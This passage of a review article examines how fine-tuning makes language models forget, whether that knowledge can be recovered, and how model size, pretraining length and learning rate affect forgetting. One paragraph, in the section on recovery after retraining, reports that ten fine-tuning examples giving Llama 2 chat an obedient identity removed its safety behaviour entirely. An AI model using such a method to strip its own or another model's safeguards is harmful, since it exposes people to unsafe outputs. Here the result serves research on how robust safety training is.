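A model can also answer as if it had been given a different task. In *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained models on a long sequence of tasks. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a later one was to sort questions by topic. Before the later training, a model correctly answered "entailment" for a pair of sentences. Afterward, it answered "Health and Wellness", one of the topics from the later task.

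The model may also do the task but ignore part of the prompt. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following instructions about format. For example, it solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote a capital R where the prompt required lowercase. After the legal instruction tuning by Thede and colleagues, the models gave shorter answers, which therefore covered less of what the questions asked for, by 14.1% for the Llama models and 18.5% for the Gemma models.

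### How much comes back after retraining?

Researchers can test whether knowledge has survived by retraining the model briefly and checking which knowledge it can express again. The retraining data must not contain the answers to the test questions, because the model could then learn them anew.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, met this condition by inventing 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university and three other attributes. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new ones. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 updates on the new people.

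The team then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 updates recovered to nearly 100%, and the final model to 96%. Learning one invented person's birthday doesn't reveal another's, so the model must have kept almost all of these facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that the model keeps the knowledge but loses its alignment with the task, meaning its ability to apply what it knows.

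The experiment shows that the facts survived, but not that a little retraining would recover them. The retraining used half of the old data, which would be about 300,000 questions at one per attribute.

The same team's safety experiment needed much less data. Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on ten examples that taught it to adopt an obedient identity lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then raised the score to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, because models can learn a stock refusal very quickly from scratch. Training a model without any safety training on the same ten refusals would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

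On TRACE, models sometimes recover old skills without retraining on them. Scores on the monetary policy task, for example, rose again after training on arithmetic. Arithmetic problems don't teach a model to interpret monetary policy, so it must have kept the skill. Zheng, Cai and colleagues saw similar rebounds when they trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on the same sequence of tasks.

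Longer training can do lasting damage. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model for ten passes over the Alpaca instructions. To restore the style of text the model knew from pretraining, they then trained copies saved at different stages on ordinary web text, using as many tokens as one pass over the instructions. Each copy again predicted web text about as well as the original model.

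Early in tuning, the restored copies matched or beat the original model on MMLU and on a second multiple-choice test. After four passes, they scored lower than the original. Zhang, Cao and colleagues call the first stage pseudo forgetting and the second actual forgetting.

The differences behind this result are small. The plotted MMLU scores for this model all lie between roughly 41% and 47%. The restored copies had also received extra web text, while the original model they were compared with had not. That text alone may have changed the scores, which would move the point at which actual forgetting seems to begin.

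### A changed choice of task

Jiang and colleagues looked inside the model for the cause. They start from the idea that a model does two things when it answers: it works out from the input which task it faces, and then it carries out that task. In simplified form:

probability of an answer = the sum, over possible tasks, of (probability of the task given the input) × (probability of the answer given the task and the input)

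Fine-tuning could damage either factor. If it damages the first, the model still has the old skill but applies a different one.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues used function vectors, lists of numbers that represent a task inside the model. They first gave the model worked examples with shuffled answers, which usually made it fail. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time (a component that moves information between positions in the text) with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They added together the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector.

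Adding the original model's vector for HellaSwag during the test raised the fine-tuned model's score by 7.3 points on average. Subtracting the vector of the most recently learned task also helped, in one case raising the HellaSwag score from 39.5% to 49.1%. Neither method changed the weights, so the model must still have been able to answer some of the questions it had been getting wrong. The reported gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team tried five layers and reported the best result.

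Jiang and colleagues conclude that new functions overshadow the old ones without overwriting them, but another of their results complicates this. The smaller Llama 2 model's performance fell much more when it was tested with five worked examples than without them, even though the examples should have made clear which task it faced. The researchers suggest that training had also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. If so, the model had lost a useful general skill, even if its knowledge was intact.

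### Fast suppression and slow loss

If behaviour changes before knowledge disappears, the length of training should decide which of the two a test detects. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both over time. (This is a different team from the one that trained the BLOOMZ models.)

Researchers trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several (for example, six) equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the input, the models still treated it as equivalent to the ones they produced, and this broke down only after orders of magnitude more updates.

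The team explains the two speeds by how the weights move. With the Adam optimizer, each update changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. When the updates keep pushing in one direction, the distance after t updates grows as η × t. When they fluctuate at random, they partly cancel and the distance grows only as η × √t. The number of updates needed to move a weight by a distance d is therefore:

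steady push: t ≈ d / η

random drift: t ≈ (d / η)²

Tripling the learning rate should make a change caused by a consistent training signal three times as fast, and one caused by accumulated noise nine times as fast. Across three learning rates, the suppression of behaviour sped up as expected for a consistent signal, and the later decay of the internal representations sped up as expected for accumulated noise. This supports the view that these are their causes.

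A model with 34 million parameters, trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English, behaved similarly. It stopped writing French long before 100 updates. When the team trained it on both languages again from that point, its French returned almost immediately. After 1,000 or more updates, relearning French took nearly as long as it did for a model that had only ever learned English.

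So the slow process isn't always slow. A hundred updates is less than a tenth of the TRACE sequence. But this model was tiny, and its learning rate was six times higher than the one for full fine-tuning on TRACE, so the figure doesn't carry over to models with billions of parameters.

A model may still retain facts even when its accuracy falls for reasons unrelated to format. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model first learned to answer questions in the required form. It then correctly answered 93% of questions about facts it already knew that were not in its fine-tuning data. This score fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but stayed stable when the fine-tuning data contained only facts it already knew. The question format was the same throughout, so learning the new facts must have caused the fall.

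Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a way in which new facts can hide old ones. Questions about facts resemble each other ("The hometown of … is …"), so an update for one fact also moves the model's internal states for the others. In their simplified model, the state for an old fact moves at a rate of about:

−α × (average error signal from the new facts)

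Here α measures how similar the questions are to each other. The old facts all move in the same direction, towards the new answers, so the model answers incorrectly, but the differences between the old facts remain.

Palit and colleagues tested whether forgotten knowledge is lost or only no longer expressed by teaching OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, facts about invented people. The model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned the new ones, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall didn't recover by itself. But removing a single direction from the change that training made to each weight matrix brought most of the old facts back, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. With the invented people, this edit removed the collapse but not the slow decline, so some of the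 knowledge was probably lost. The study covered only one pretrained model.

### Do larger models recover more or less?

Most of these experiments don't compare recovery across model sizes. Zheng, Cai and colleagues used a single model for each of their practical tests. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 at two sizes but didn't compare how much the function vectors restored in each. Luo, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use one formatting style, and saw the two speeds only in some cases. They didn't test how fast the models relearned the other styles.

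Two studies compare model sizes, and they disagree. Zhang, Cao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Web text failed to restore its original scores after two passes of instruction tuning, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model reached that point after four. They conclude that larger models are more likely to lose knowledge permanently.

If this is right, format alone doesn't explain the larger losses in larger models. But the comparison rests on one model of each size and one instruction dataset. The paper gives a single learning rate, which may have caused more forgetting in the larger model. It also reports only when each model first fell below its original score, not how far it fell. The 13-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores all lie within about four points of each other, so a small fluctuation could shift that point by a pass or more.

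Sun and colleagues found the opposite. They trained their models to write a short explanation before each answer. After the full sequence of tasks, they gave each model the beginning of a correct explanation and let it continue. The table shows how much of the explanation each model needed to return steadily to its earlier performance on two tasks about whether one sentence follows from another. It also shows each model's average drop from its best scores on all earlier tasks.

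| Model | Fall on earlier tasks (points) | Share of explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 53.18 | 80% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 30.19 | 60% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 17.87 | 50% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 13.54 | 40% |

Larger models forgot less and needed less help, but the only two models from the same family, the Llama 2 pair, differ by just one step of 10 percentage points. Sun and colleagues also found that anything beyond the first 20% of an explanation starts to reveal information about the answer. All four models needed more than 20%, so the larger ones may simply have been better at completing a partial explanation.

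Their second test does not give the model the explanation. An automated search looked for a meaningless string that would make the model answer correctly again when added to the prompt, and it succeeded in more than 90% of sampled cases. But the search used the correct answer or part of a correct explanation as its target, so it may have pushed the model towards the right answer as well as uncovering an old ability. Running the same search on a model that had never learned the tasks would show how often this happens. Sun and colleagues do not report a trend with model size for this test.

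*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) provides indirect evidence on whether the knowledge is lost. The researchers trained models with 19 million to 1.21 billion parameters on sequences of classification tasks. On one sequence of 15 tasks, accuracy fell from about 98% to 10%. They then froze the models and trained a simple new classifier on their internal states, using data from all 15 tasks. This classifier's accuracy barely fell over the sequence. That is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than it seems, because the method also worked well on models that had started the sequence with random weights. A new classifier can learn a simple task even when the model has no earlier knowledge of it to preserve.

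In *Reawakening knowledge* (2024), models trained repeatedly on the same documents in a fixed order began to recover their performance on a document shortly before they were trained on it again. This happened only in models above a certain capacity. The result suggests that larger networks can regain access to old material more easily, but real sequences of instruction tasks rarely repeat in a cycle.

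### Could larger models only look more forgetful?

One hypothesis is that a larger model might adopt the format of a new task after fewer examples and then apply it where it doesn't belong. It would then lose more points than a small model on an ordinary exam, even if both kept the same share of their knowledge. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model learned to give answers in the right form within a few updates, but they don't report whether the 13-billion-parameter model was faster. Their recovery result counts against the hypothesis, because the larger model's loss persisted after they restored its old style of text.

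A direct test would take one model family at several sizes and train each on the same narrow tasks, with the learning rate chosen separately for each size, until all had learned the tasks equally well. Researchers would then give every fine-tuned model a short recovery course: questions in the exam's format, on facts that are not in the exam. The untouched original models would take the same course, so that anything the course teaches counts equally on both sides. This gives two measures:

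apparent loss = original model's score − fine-tuned model's score

remaining loss = original model's score after the course − fine-tuned model's score after the course

If the apparent loss grows with model size but the loss that remains after retraining does not, the larger models only appeared to forget more. If both grow, either the larger models lost more knowledge or the retraining was too short to restore it. Repeating the retraining with more questions would help distinguish these two explanations.

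The TRACE models would be a good place to start. If a short round of training on unrelated facts raised the larger Llama 2 model's MMLU score from 42% back to around 54% and barely changed the original model's, most of the best-known gap between the two sizes would be a change in how the model answers. If the score stayed near 42% however long the training lasted, the case that the larger model had lost knowledge would be much stronger.

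## How could size raise or lower forgetting?

Making a language model larger should reduce forgetting because the model has more room to store what it learns and its skills compete less for the same weights. But it could also increase forgetting, because a larger model learns new material faster and a learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for it. The outcome of an experiment may therefore depend on how the researchers trained the models.

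### Room for new information

A network can store only a limited amount of information. Marek and colleagues, citing earlier measurements, put the limit for modern language models at 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By that estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 to 28 billion bits, or about 1.8 to 3.5 gigabytes.

How much of that room is free depends on how much text the model has already learned from. Marek and colleagues compared two models with 6 million parameters each, enough to hold 12 to 24 million bits. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, or about 120 million tokens, which leaves 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token. The other was pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or about 100 billion tokens, which leaves 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits per token. A model that full has kept only the most useful patterns, and it has to lose old ones to add new ones.

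The team then trained both models on Spanish text, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily pretrained one could improve only by getting somewhat worse at English.

The team tested the effect of size by pretraining models of several sizes until they all predicted the pretraining text equally well, then training each to the same loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. A similar experiment with mathematical text gave the same result with and without replay, though replay made more difference than size.

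However, a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so this comparison combines a larger size with shorter pretraining. In released families such as BLOOM, every size has usually seen the same text. Most of the models in the comparison also had at most 46 million parameters. The team inferred their spare capacity from size and pretraining loss and did not measure it directly.

A rough calculation suggests that limited capacity is not the main cause of forgetting in models with billions of parameters. TRACE has 40,000 training examples. If each contained 1,000 bits of information that was new to the model, the total would be 40 million bits, less than 0.3% of what a 7-billion-parameter model can hold. Even a full model would need to lose only a tiny part of its knowledge to make room, but ordinary fine-tuning can destroy much more than that.

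### Fragile weights after long pretraining

Long pretraining can also make a model easier to damage through fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned versions of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining, choosing the learning rate that worked best on the new task for each version. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. It performed roughly as well as a version pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. Before tuning, the versions with more pretraining had always performed better.

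The decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. The team saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. If the decline depends on this ratio, it would begin at about 17.5 trillion tokens in the larger model. That would favour larger models whenever all sizes are trained on the same text.

Lack of room for new information cannot be the whole reason. Springer and colleagues also pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters and added random noise to their weights. With the same amount of noise, models pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text. Noise contains no new information, so this loss can't come from new knowledge taking the space of old knowledge.

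They explain the effect with a simplified network made of two d-by-d weight matrices, which learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Suppose that it learns one more feature, of strength σ, and that noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs every weight. Compared with stopping before that feature, the error on the pretraining data changes by at least:

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

A strong feature can still be worth learning. But once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning each one adds more error through noise than it removes. The model learns more of these weak features as pretraining continues.

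Fine-tuning had a similar effect to noise. At a fixed learning rate, models with longer pretraining lost more. Even when the team chose the best learning rate for each new task, too much pretraining eventually worsened results on web text after fine-tuning for four of the six datasets. A lower rate could reduce the damage, but the models then learned the new task less well.

### Competition between tasks

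A larger model may also forget less because training it on one thing interferes less with what it has learned about another. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and occasionally mixed in examples of an artificial task. In one experiment, every 100th batch included 100 of these examples. The larger models retained more of the task from one set of examples to the next, while the smaller ones lost most of what they had gained.

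The team then compared the direction in which training on ordinary text moved the weights with the direction that would improve the artificial task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In a group of neurons important for the task, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 for a 20-million-parameter model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 for a 1-billion-parameter model. Training on ordinary text therefore hardly affected the larger model's performance on the task.

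Huang and colleagues argue that a large model learns common material so well that it causes only weak updates, which leave rarer skills intact. This protection may not carry over fully to fine-tuning. A model of any size makes many errors when it starts an unfamiliar task, so its early updates are strong.

The smaller interference may also have a geometric cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* gives a heuristic formula in which the random part of the disturbance to an old fact is proportional to η/√d, where η is the learning rate and d is apparently the dimension of the model's internal states. Quadrupling d would then halve the random part at the same learning rate.

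Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the opposite problem, in which early training makes later material harder to learn. They measured how much worse a network ended up on its main task if it had first trained on something else. In small image classifiers, this gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider. The wider networks also reused fewer units across the two tasks.

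Harwani and Zheng trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters first on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, then on a mixture that was three quarters English. The gap remained at every size. They attribute this to a lack of spare capacity, because they gave the larger models more data. But none of the models was close to capacity. Their settings amount to at most 2.9 bytes of text per parameter for the smallest model and 1.4 for the largest, compared with about 80 bytes when training on 20 tokens per parameter.

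A simpler explanation is that the comparison models had more practice at English. They trained on it in 87.5% of their updates, compared with 37.5% for the models that started with other material. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase long enough for the models to finish learning, but this is doubtful with so little text per parameter. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of size in language models.

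### Two scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a result to quantities such as model size and amount of data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fitted one for forgetting. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained them further on 12 kinds of text, such as emails and scientific papers. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the pretraining text:

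loss afterwards = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

- L₀ is the loss on the pretraining text before fine-tuning.
- N is the number of parameters in the model.
- D is the number of different tokens in the new data.
- p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the new training.
- A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

Everything after L₀ is forgetting. For scientific papers, the constants are A = 1,523, B = 544, E = 0.06, α = 0.74 and β = 0.30. With 30 million new tokens and no replay, D^β is about 175, which gives:

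41 million parameters: 1,523 × 175 / 430,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.68

1.27 billion parameters: 1,523 × 175 / 5,460,000 + 0.06 ≈ 0.11

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.68 means the small model typically assigns the correct next token about half the probability it did before. For the large model, the probability falls by about a tenth. Mixing in 1% of pretraining text would reduce forgetting to about 0.22 in the small model and 0.07 in the large one.

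The benefit of size depends on the new text. The exponent α ranges from 0.32 for general web pages to 0.81 for old books, so doubling the model's size removes between 20% and 43% of the forgetting above the constant E. The law also implies that the ratio of data to model size does not by itself determine forgetting, which the translation experiments of Liu and Niehues left open. With the constants for scientific papers, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much new data, would forget only 36% as much as the smaller one, again not counting E.

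All the models were pretrained on roughly 100 tokens per parameter, so having seen less text for their size does not explain why the larger ones forgot less. But the learning rate is a possible confounder. Bethune and colleagues set it to one thirtieth of each model's peak pretraining rate, so the two largest models trained at less than a third of the rate of the other three.

One of their checks suggests that this was not the main cause. They refitted the law using only the three smaller models, which shared one learning rate, and it predicted the two larger models' losses on pretraining text with an average error of 0.83%. The check is coarse, because forgetting is only a small part of a large model's total loss. In addition, the law describes continued training on plain text rather than instruction tuning, and the largest model in the study is much smaller than the 7 and 13 billion parameter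 models in TRACE.

A law with a similar name concerns something else. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that forgetting rose in a straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

forgetting = s − c × (loss on the new data)

For a set of instructions, c was 1.73 and s was 2.05, so reducing the loss by 0.1 came with an increase in forgetting of about 0.17. For recent news articles, c was 1.06 and s was 3.13, and the same reduction came with an increase of about 0.11. Forgetting here means how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the words that the original model would have chosen on Wikipedia text. The line accounted for 94.5% of the variation in forgetting for the instructions and 97.4% for the news.

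Kalajdzievski also found that forgetting increased with the number of parameters in a LoRA adapter. The study varied the adapter's rank, which determines its size, from 8 to 256, but always used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The law therefore describes the effect of training more parameters on the same model, and does not show that larger models forget more.

Kalajdzievski suggests that larger models forget more mainly because they reach a lower loss on the new data. Bethune and colleagues' larger models reached a lower loss on the new text but forgot less, which counts against this as a general rule. Kalajdzievski's straight-line fit between loss and forgetting also tended to underestimate forgetting when applied to very different numbers of trained parameters, even within the same model.

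### One learning rate for every width

Larger models usually have wider layers, and a wide layer can respond more strongly to the same learning rate. Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of d inputs, where d is the width:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Adam moves every weight by about η, the learning rate, and for the example that the model is learning from, these small changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so they add up:

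change in output ≈ η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_d|)

If the inputs stay about the same size, doubling the width doubles the change. Halving the learning rate would cancel this out. In the noise formula from Springer and colleagues, the damage from each feature also grows with the width d when every weight receives the same amount of noise.

Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models during pretraining, as the BLOOM team did. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, but the model may also learn the new task in fewer steps, so it will not necessarily forget more. The question is whether higher learning rates cause more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

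Marek and colleagues trained small models, with 6 million parameters, to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish at different learning rates. Lower rates led to less forgetting, but only up to a point. Below a certain rate, halving it again doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting.

A higher learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting. This could put larger models at a disadvantage, since developers often pretrain them at lower rates. But the experiment used only one model size, so it can't show whether forgetting depends on the rate itself or on the rate relative to the model's width.

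The learning rate used in fine-tuning matters in much larger models too. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use software tools. A lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of earlier ability. On chemistry questions, choosing settings only for the best new-task score gained 2.2 more points on the new task than choosing them for both new and earlier abilities, but lost 7.1 more points of earlier ability. The main findings were the same at 14 billion parameters.

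Better settings did not always prevent forgetting. On questions from the US bar exam, the best compromise Joshi and colleagues found gained 23.3 points but still lost 9.9 points of earlier ability. Most of the losses in their experiments were on tests that require a written answer, such as programming and mathematics, while scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU were fairly stable.

None of these studies varies width and learning rate independently during fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who searched over learning rates and found the same trade-off across sizes. This result is consistent with poorly chosen learning rates having caused the earlier differences, but it is equally consistent with width never having mattered.

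### Equal passes, unequal learning

Researchers often give every model the same number of passes over the new data. A larger model can learn more from each pass, so it may forget more just because it has changed more.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) measured how well models of different sizes reproduced the text they had trained on. The score for exact wording grew as the 0.269th power of model size, so a model ten times as large would score 86% higher. The score for answering paraphrased questions grew as the 0.111th power, which would be a 29% increase for the same change in size. Larger models thus learn the text more thoroughly, especially its exact wording.

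A second law from Bethune and colleagues gives the lowest loss that a model reaches on unseen text of the same kind as the new training text. For 30 million tokens of scientific papers, this loss is about 2.16 at 41 million parameters and 1.78 at 1.27 billion. The larger model would have passed 2.16 earlier in training, or might have started below it, so comparing the models at that loss would probably favour the larger one even more.

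Comparing models at matched new-task loss means choosing a target loss, training each model until it reaches it, and then testing the model's earlier abilities. This can favour larger models, because they often start closer to the target. Suppose a small model starts with a loss of 3.0 and a large one with 2.6, and both stop at 2.4. The small model has improved by 0.6 and the large one by 0.2.

Matching the improvement has the opposite problem, because the large model would have to reach a loss of 2.0, and the last part of that reduction may be harder than anything the small model had to learn. Plotting earlier ability against new-task loss throughout training would show both comparisons. Marek and colleagues partly avoided the problem by starting with models that had the same pretraining loss.

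One model can have changed much more than another even at the same new-task loss. Joshi and colleagues found that neither this loss nor the distance the weights moved during training distinguished runs that forgot a lot from runs that forgot little. This limits how far the straight-line law can extend. Kalajdzievski varied the adapter's rank and the length of training, whereas Joshi and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size.

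Shenfeld and colleagues had more success with KL divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. They compared the fine-tuned model's answers on the new task with the original model's, and found that the further the answers had moved, the more the model had forgotten. A curve fitted to this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. This is another reason to tune the settings for each model size before matching the loss, because without tuning, one model may change far more than necessary to reach the target.

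### Which explanations fit the earlier results?

The table compares these mechanisms with the experiments in which larger models seemed to forget more. For BLOOMZ, that trend mostly disappeared after correction for chance. The predicted effects of capacity and long pretraining depend on the assumption that models of all sizes were trained on the same text.

| Mechanism | Expected forgetting in larger models | BLOOMZ | mT0 | 13-billion chat models |
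|---|---|---|---|---|
| More spare capacity | Less | Fits the corrected reading scores | Wrong direction | Wrong direction |
| Less fragility from long pretraining | Less | Fits the corrected reading scores | Wrong direction | Wrong direction |
| Less competition between tasks | Less | Fits the corrected reading scores | Wrong direction | Wrong direction |
| Same learning rate despite greater width | More | Fits only the uncorrected trend | Fits | Fits, if a small increase can do great damage |
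| More learning per pass | More | No sign at 3 and 7.1 billion | Unknown | No sign in task scores |

A lack of capacity cannot explain why the larger model in each family lost more, because it had seen fewer pretraining tokens per parameter and so had more room. With about 1 trillion tokens of pretraining, the smaller mT0 model had seen roughly 830 tokens per parameter and the larger one 270. Springer and colleagues put the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 1.8 trillion tokens, or about 260 per parameter. The 13-billion model learned from the same amount of text, or about 140 tokens per parameter. Extending Bethune and colleagues' law for scientific papers to these sizes would give the 13-billion model about 37% less forgetting above E than the 7-billion model, but on TRACE the 13-billion model forgot more.

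There is also little evidence that larger models learn more per pass. BLOOMZ-7.1B did not learn more than BLOOMZ-3B, and the larger chat models did not learn the TRACE tasks noticeably better than the smaller ones. The larger chat models could still have memorised more of the training examples, since training on most of the tasks involved five passes over the same data. Test scores would not show this, so checking it would mean comparing the models' loss on the training examples.

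The learning rate is the best remaining explanation for the mT0 result. The larger model's layers are twice as wide as the smaller model's (2,048 versus 1,024), and Luo and colleagues used the same rate for both. The learning rate's effect should be even stronger in BLOOMZ, whose largest model is 2.7 times as wide as its smallest. Greater capacity may have offset that effect, and the smallest models may have received twice as many updates. But the mT0 result comes from a single pair of models, so the difference between the two families could also be chance.

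The chat models differ only slightly in width (5,120 compared with 4,096). A 25% larger change at each step seems too small to explain the large gap on MMLU. It could be enough if the smaller model was already close to the point where training becomes destructive. Joshi and colleagues found such a point, where a somewhat higher learning rate hardly changed the new-task score but greatly increased forgetting.

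Some evidence counts against this explanation. Meta pretrained both sizes of Llama 2 with the same peak learning rate, so the larger model evidently tolerated the same rate as the smaller one during pretraining. Marek and colleagues found that replay prevented most of the forgetting caused by high learning rates in small models, but replay did not close the gap on TRACE. The losses that Joshi and colleagues saw at high rates were mainly in written answers, whereas the larger chat models also lost a great deal on MMLU.

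## Why do image classifiers show the opposite trend?

Larger image classifiers forget less in some experiments but not in others. Size helps most reliably in pretrained networks, and least in networks that start from random weights and train for a long time. The best-known image experiments also mainly measure how well a network still performs its previous task, whereas the dispute about language models is mostly about general ability.

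### Pretraining and width

Ramasesh and colleagues studied ResNets, which scan an image with small filters, and Vision Transformers, which cut it into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They pretrained every network on about 14 million labelled images, then taught it two tasks in turn. In the main experiment, the network first learned to tell apart planes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

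The smallest transformer (5.7 million parameters) lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first task while learning the second, and the largest (86.7 million) lost less than 0.5%. ResNets with 14 to 62.6 million parameters also forgot less as their size increased. In a sequence of ten tasks, the largest transformer lost an average of 1.8% in accuracy per task.

Without pretraining, ResNets of every size forgot roughly the same amount. Pretrained networks also learn the first task better, so the team stopped training them early, at the same accuracy as the networks without pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot less, and the larger ones still did best.

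Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, found that larger networks can forget less even without pretraining, if they are made wider. They trained a two-layer network to read handwritten digits at five rotations. Widening its layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points. On 20 tasks with photos, making a ResNet eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each task slightly better, so the drop in forgetting can't be explained by their having learned less to begin with.

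Extra depth had no such benefit. Of two networks with about 3.6 million parameters, the wide one with 10 layers forgot 29.4 points and the narrow one with 28 layers forgot 36.2. The location of the extra width also mattered. In a three-layer network, widening only the first layer from 64 to 1,024 units cut forgetting from 37.2 to 29.8 points, while widening only the last layer had no effect.

This may explain why Ramasesh and colleagues saw no benefit from size without pretraining, since their ResNets differed in depth but not width. They also trained these networks for 15,000 updates per task, or about 300 passes over the data, while Mirzadeh and colleagues used five passes.

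In a small robotics experiment, larger models also forgot less than smaller ones when neither was pretrained. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), the smallest robot-control model had a forgetting score of 0.110, where higher is worse. Enlarging its vision component from about 0.5 million to 400 million parameters lowered the score to 0.026. When the language and action component was also larger, the model got slightly better at earlier tasks.

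### A test on language models

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, a range that covers all the BLOOMZ models. They trained each model on film reviews for 1,500 updates and then on English Wikipedia for 10,000, and measured how often it predicted the next token correctly. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size.

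This is weaker evidence than the image results. A larger model predicts both kinds of text better to begin with, so its combined accuracy could be higher even if it lost as many points as a smaller one. The training data were also plain text instead of instructions, and the test covered only the two kinds of text used in training. Even so, the result shows that the difference between images and language does not fully explain the apparent conflict.

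### When size does not help image networks

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) varied both network width and training time. After five passes over each task's data, wider ResNets forgot less, but mainly because they had learned the tasks less well and so had less to forget. After 50 passes, forgetting no longer fell as width increased.

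Wider networks learned more in the experiments by Mirzadeh and colleagues, so the explanation that wider networks learned less does not fit their results. One possible reason is that Mirzadeh and colleagues chose training settings separately for each network, whereas Wenger and colleagues used one learning rate for ResNets of every width.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) also found that width made little difference to forgetting. It trained three types of image network for 30 passes per task, long enough for them to classify every training image correctly. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) found that greater width did reduce forgetting in simple feed-forward networks, but the benefit levelled off in very wide ones.

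In *The Impact of Model Size on Catastrophic Forgetting in Online Continual Learning*, Lee (2024) trained ResNets from random weights on a stream of photos, with two new classes per task and a store of 500 old images for replay. Average accuracy over the stream was 61.1% for an 18-layer ResNet and 45.9% for a 50-layer one. A narrower version of the 18-layer network did best, at 66.5%.

Networks with lower accuracy did not always forget more. When the data arrived as a stream, the 50-layer network forgot the most and the 34-layer network forgot the least. When the networks had full access to each task's data, the 50-layer network had the lowest cumulative forgetting. Larger networks may simply have learned too slowly from the stream, especially since Lee used the same learning rate for all networks. The study therefore shows that large networks can do badly at continual learning, but gives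 little evidence that they forget more.

### Lazy and feature-learning networks

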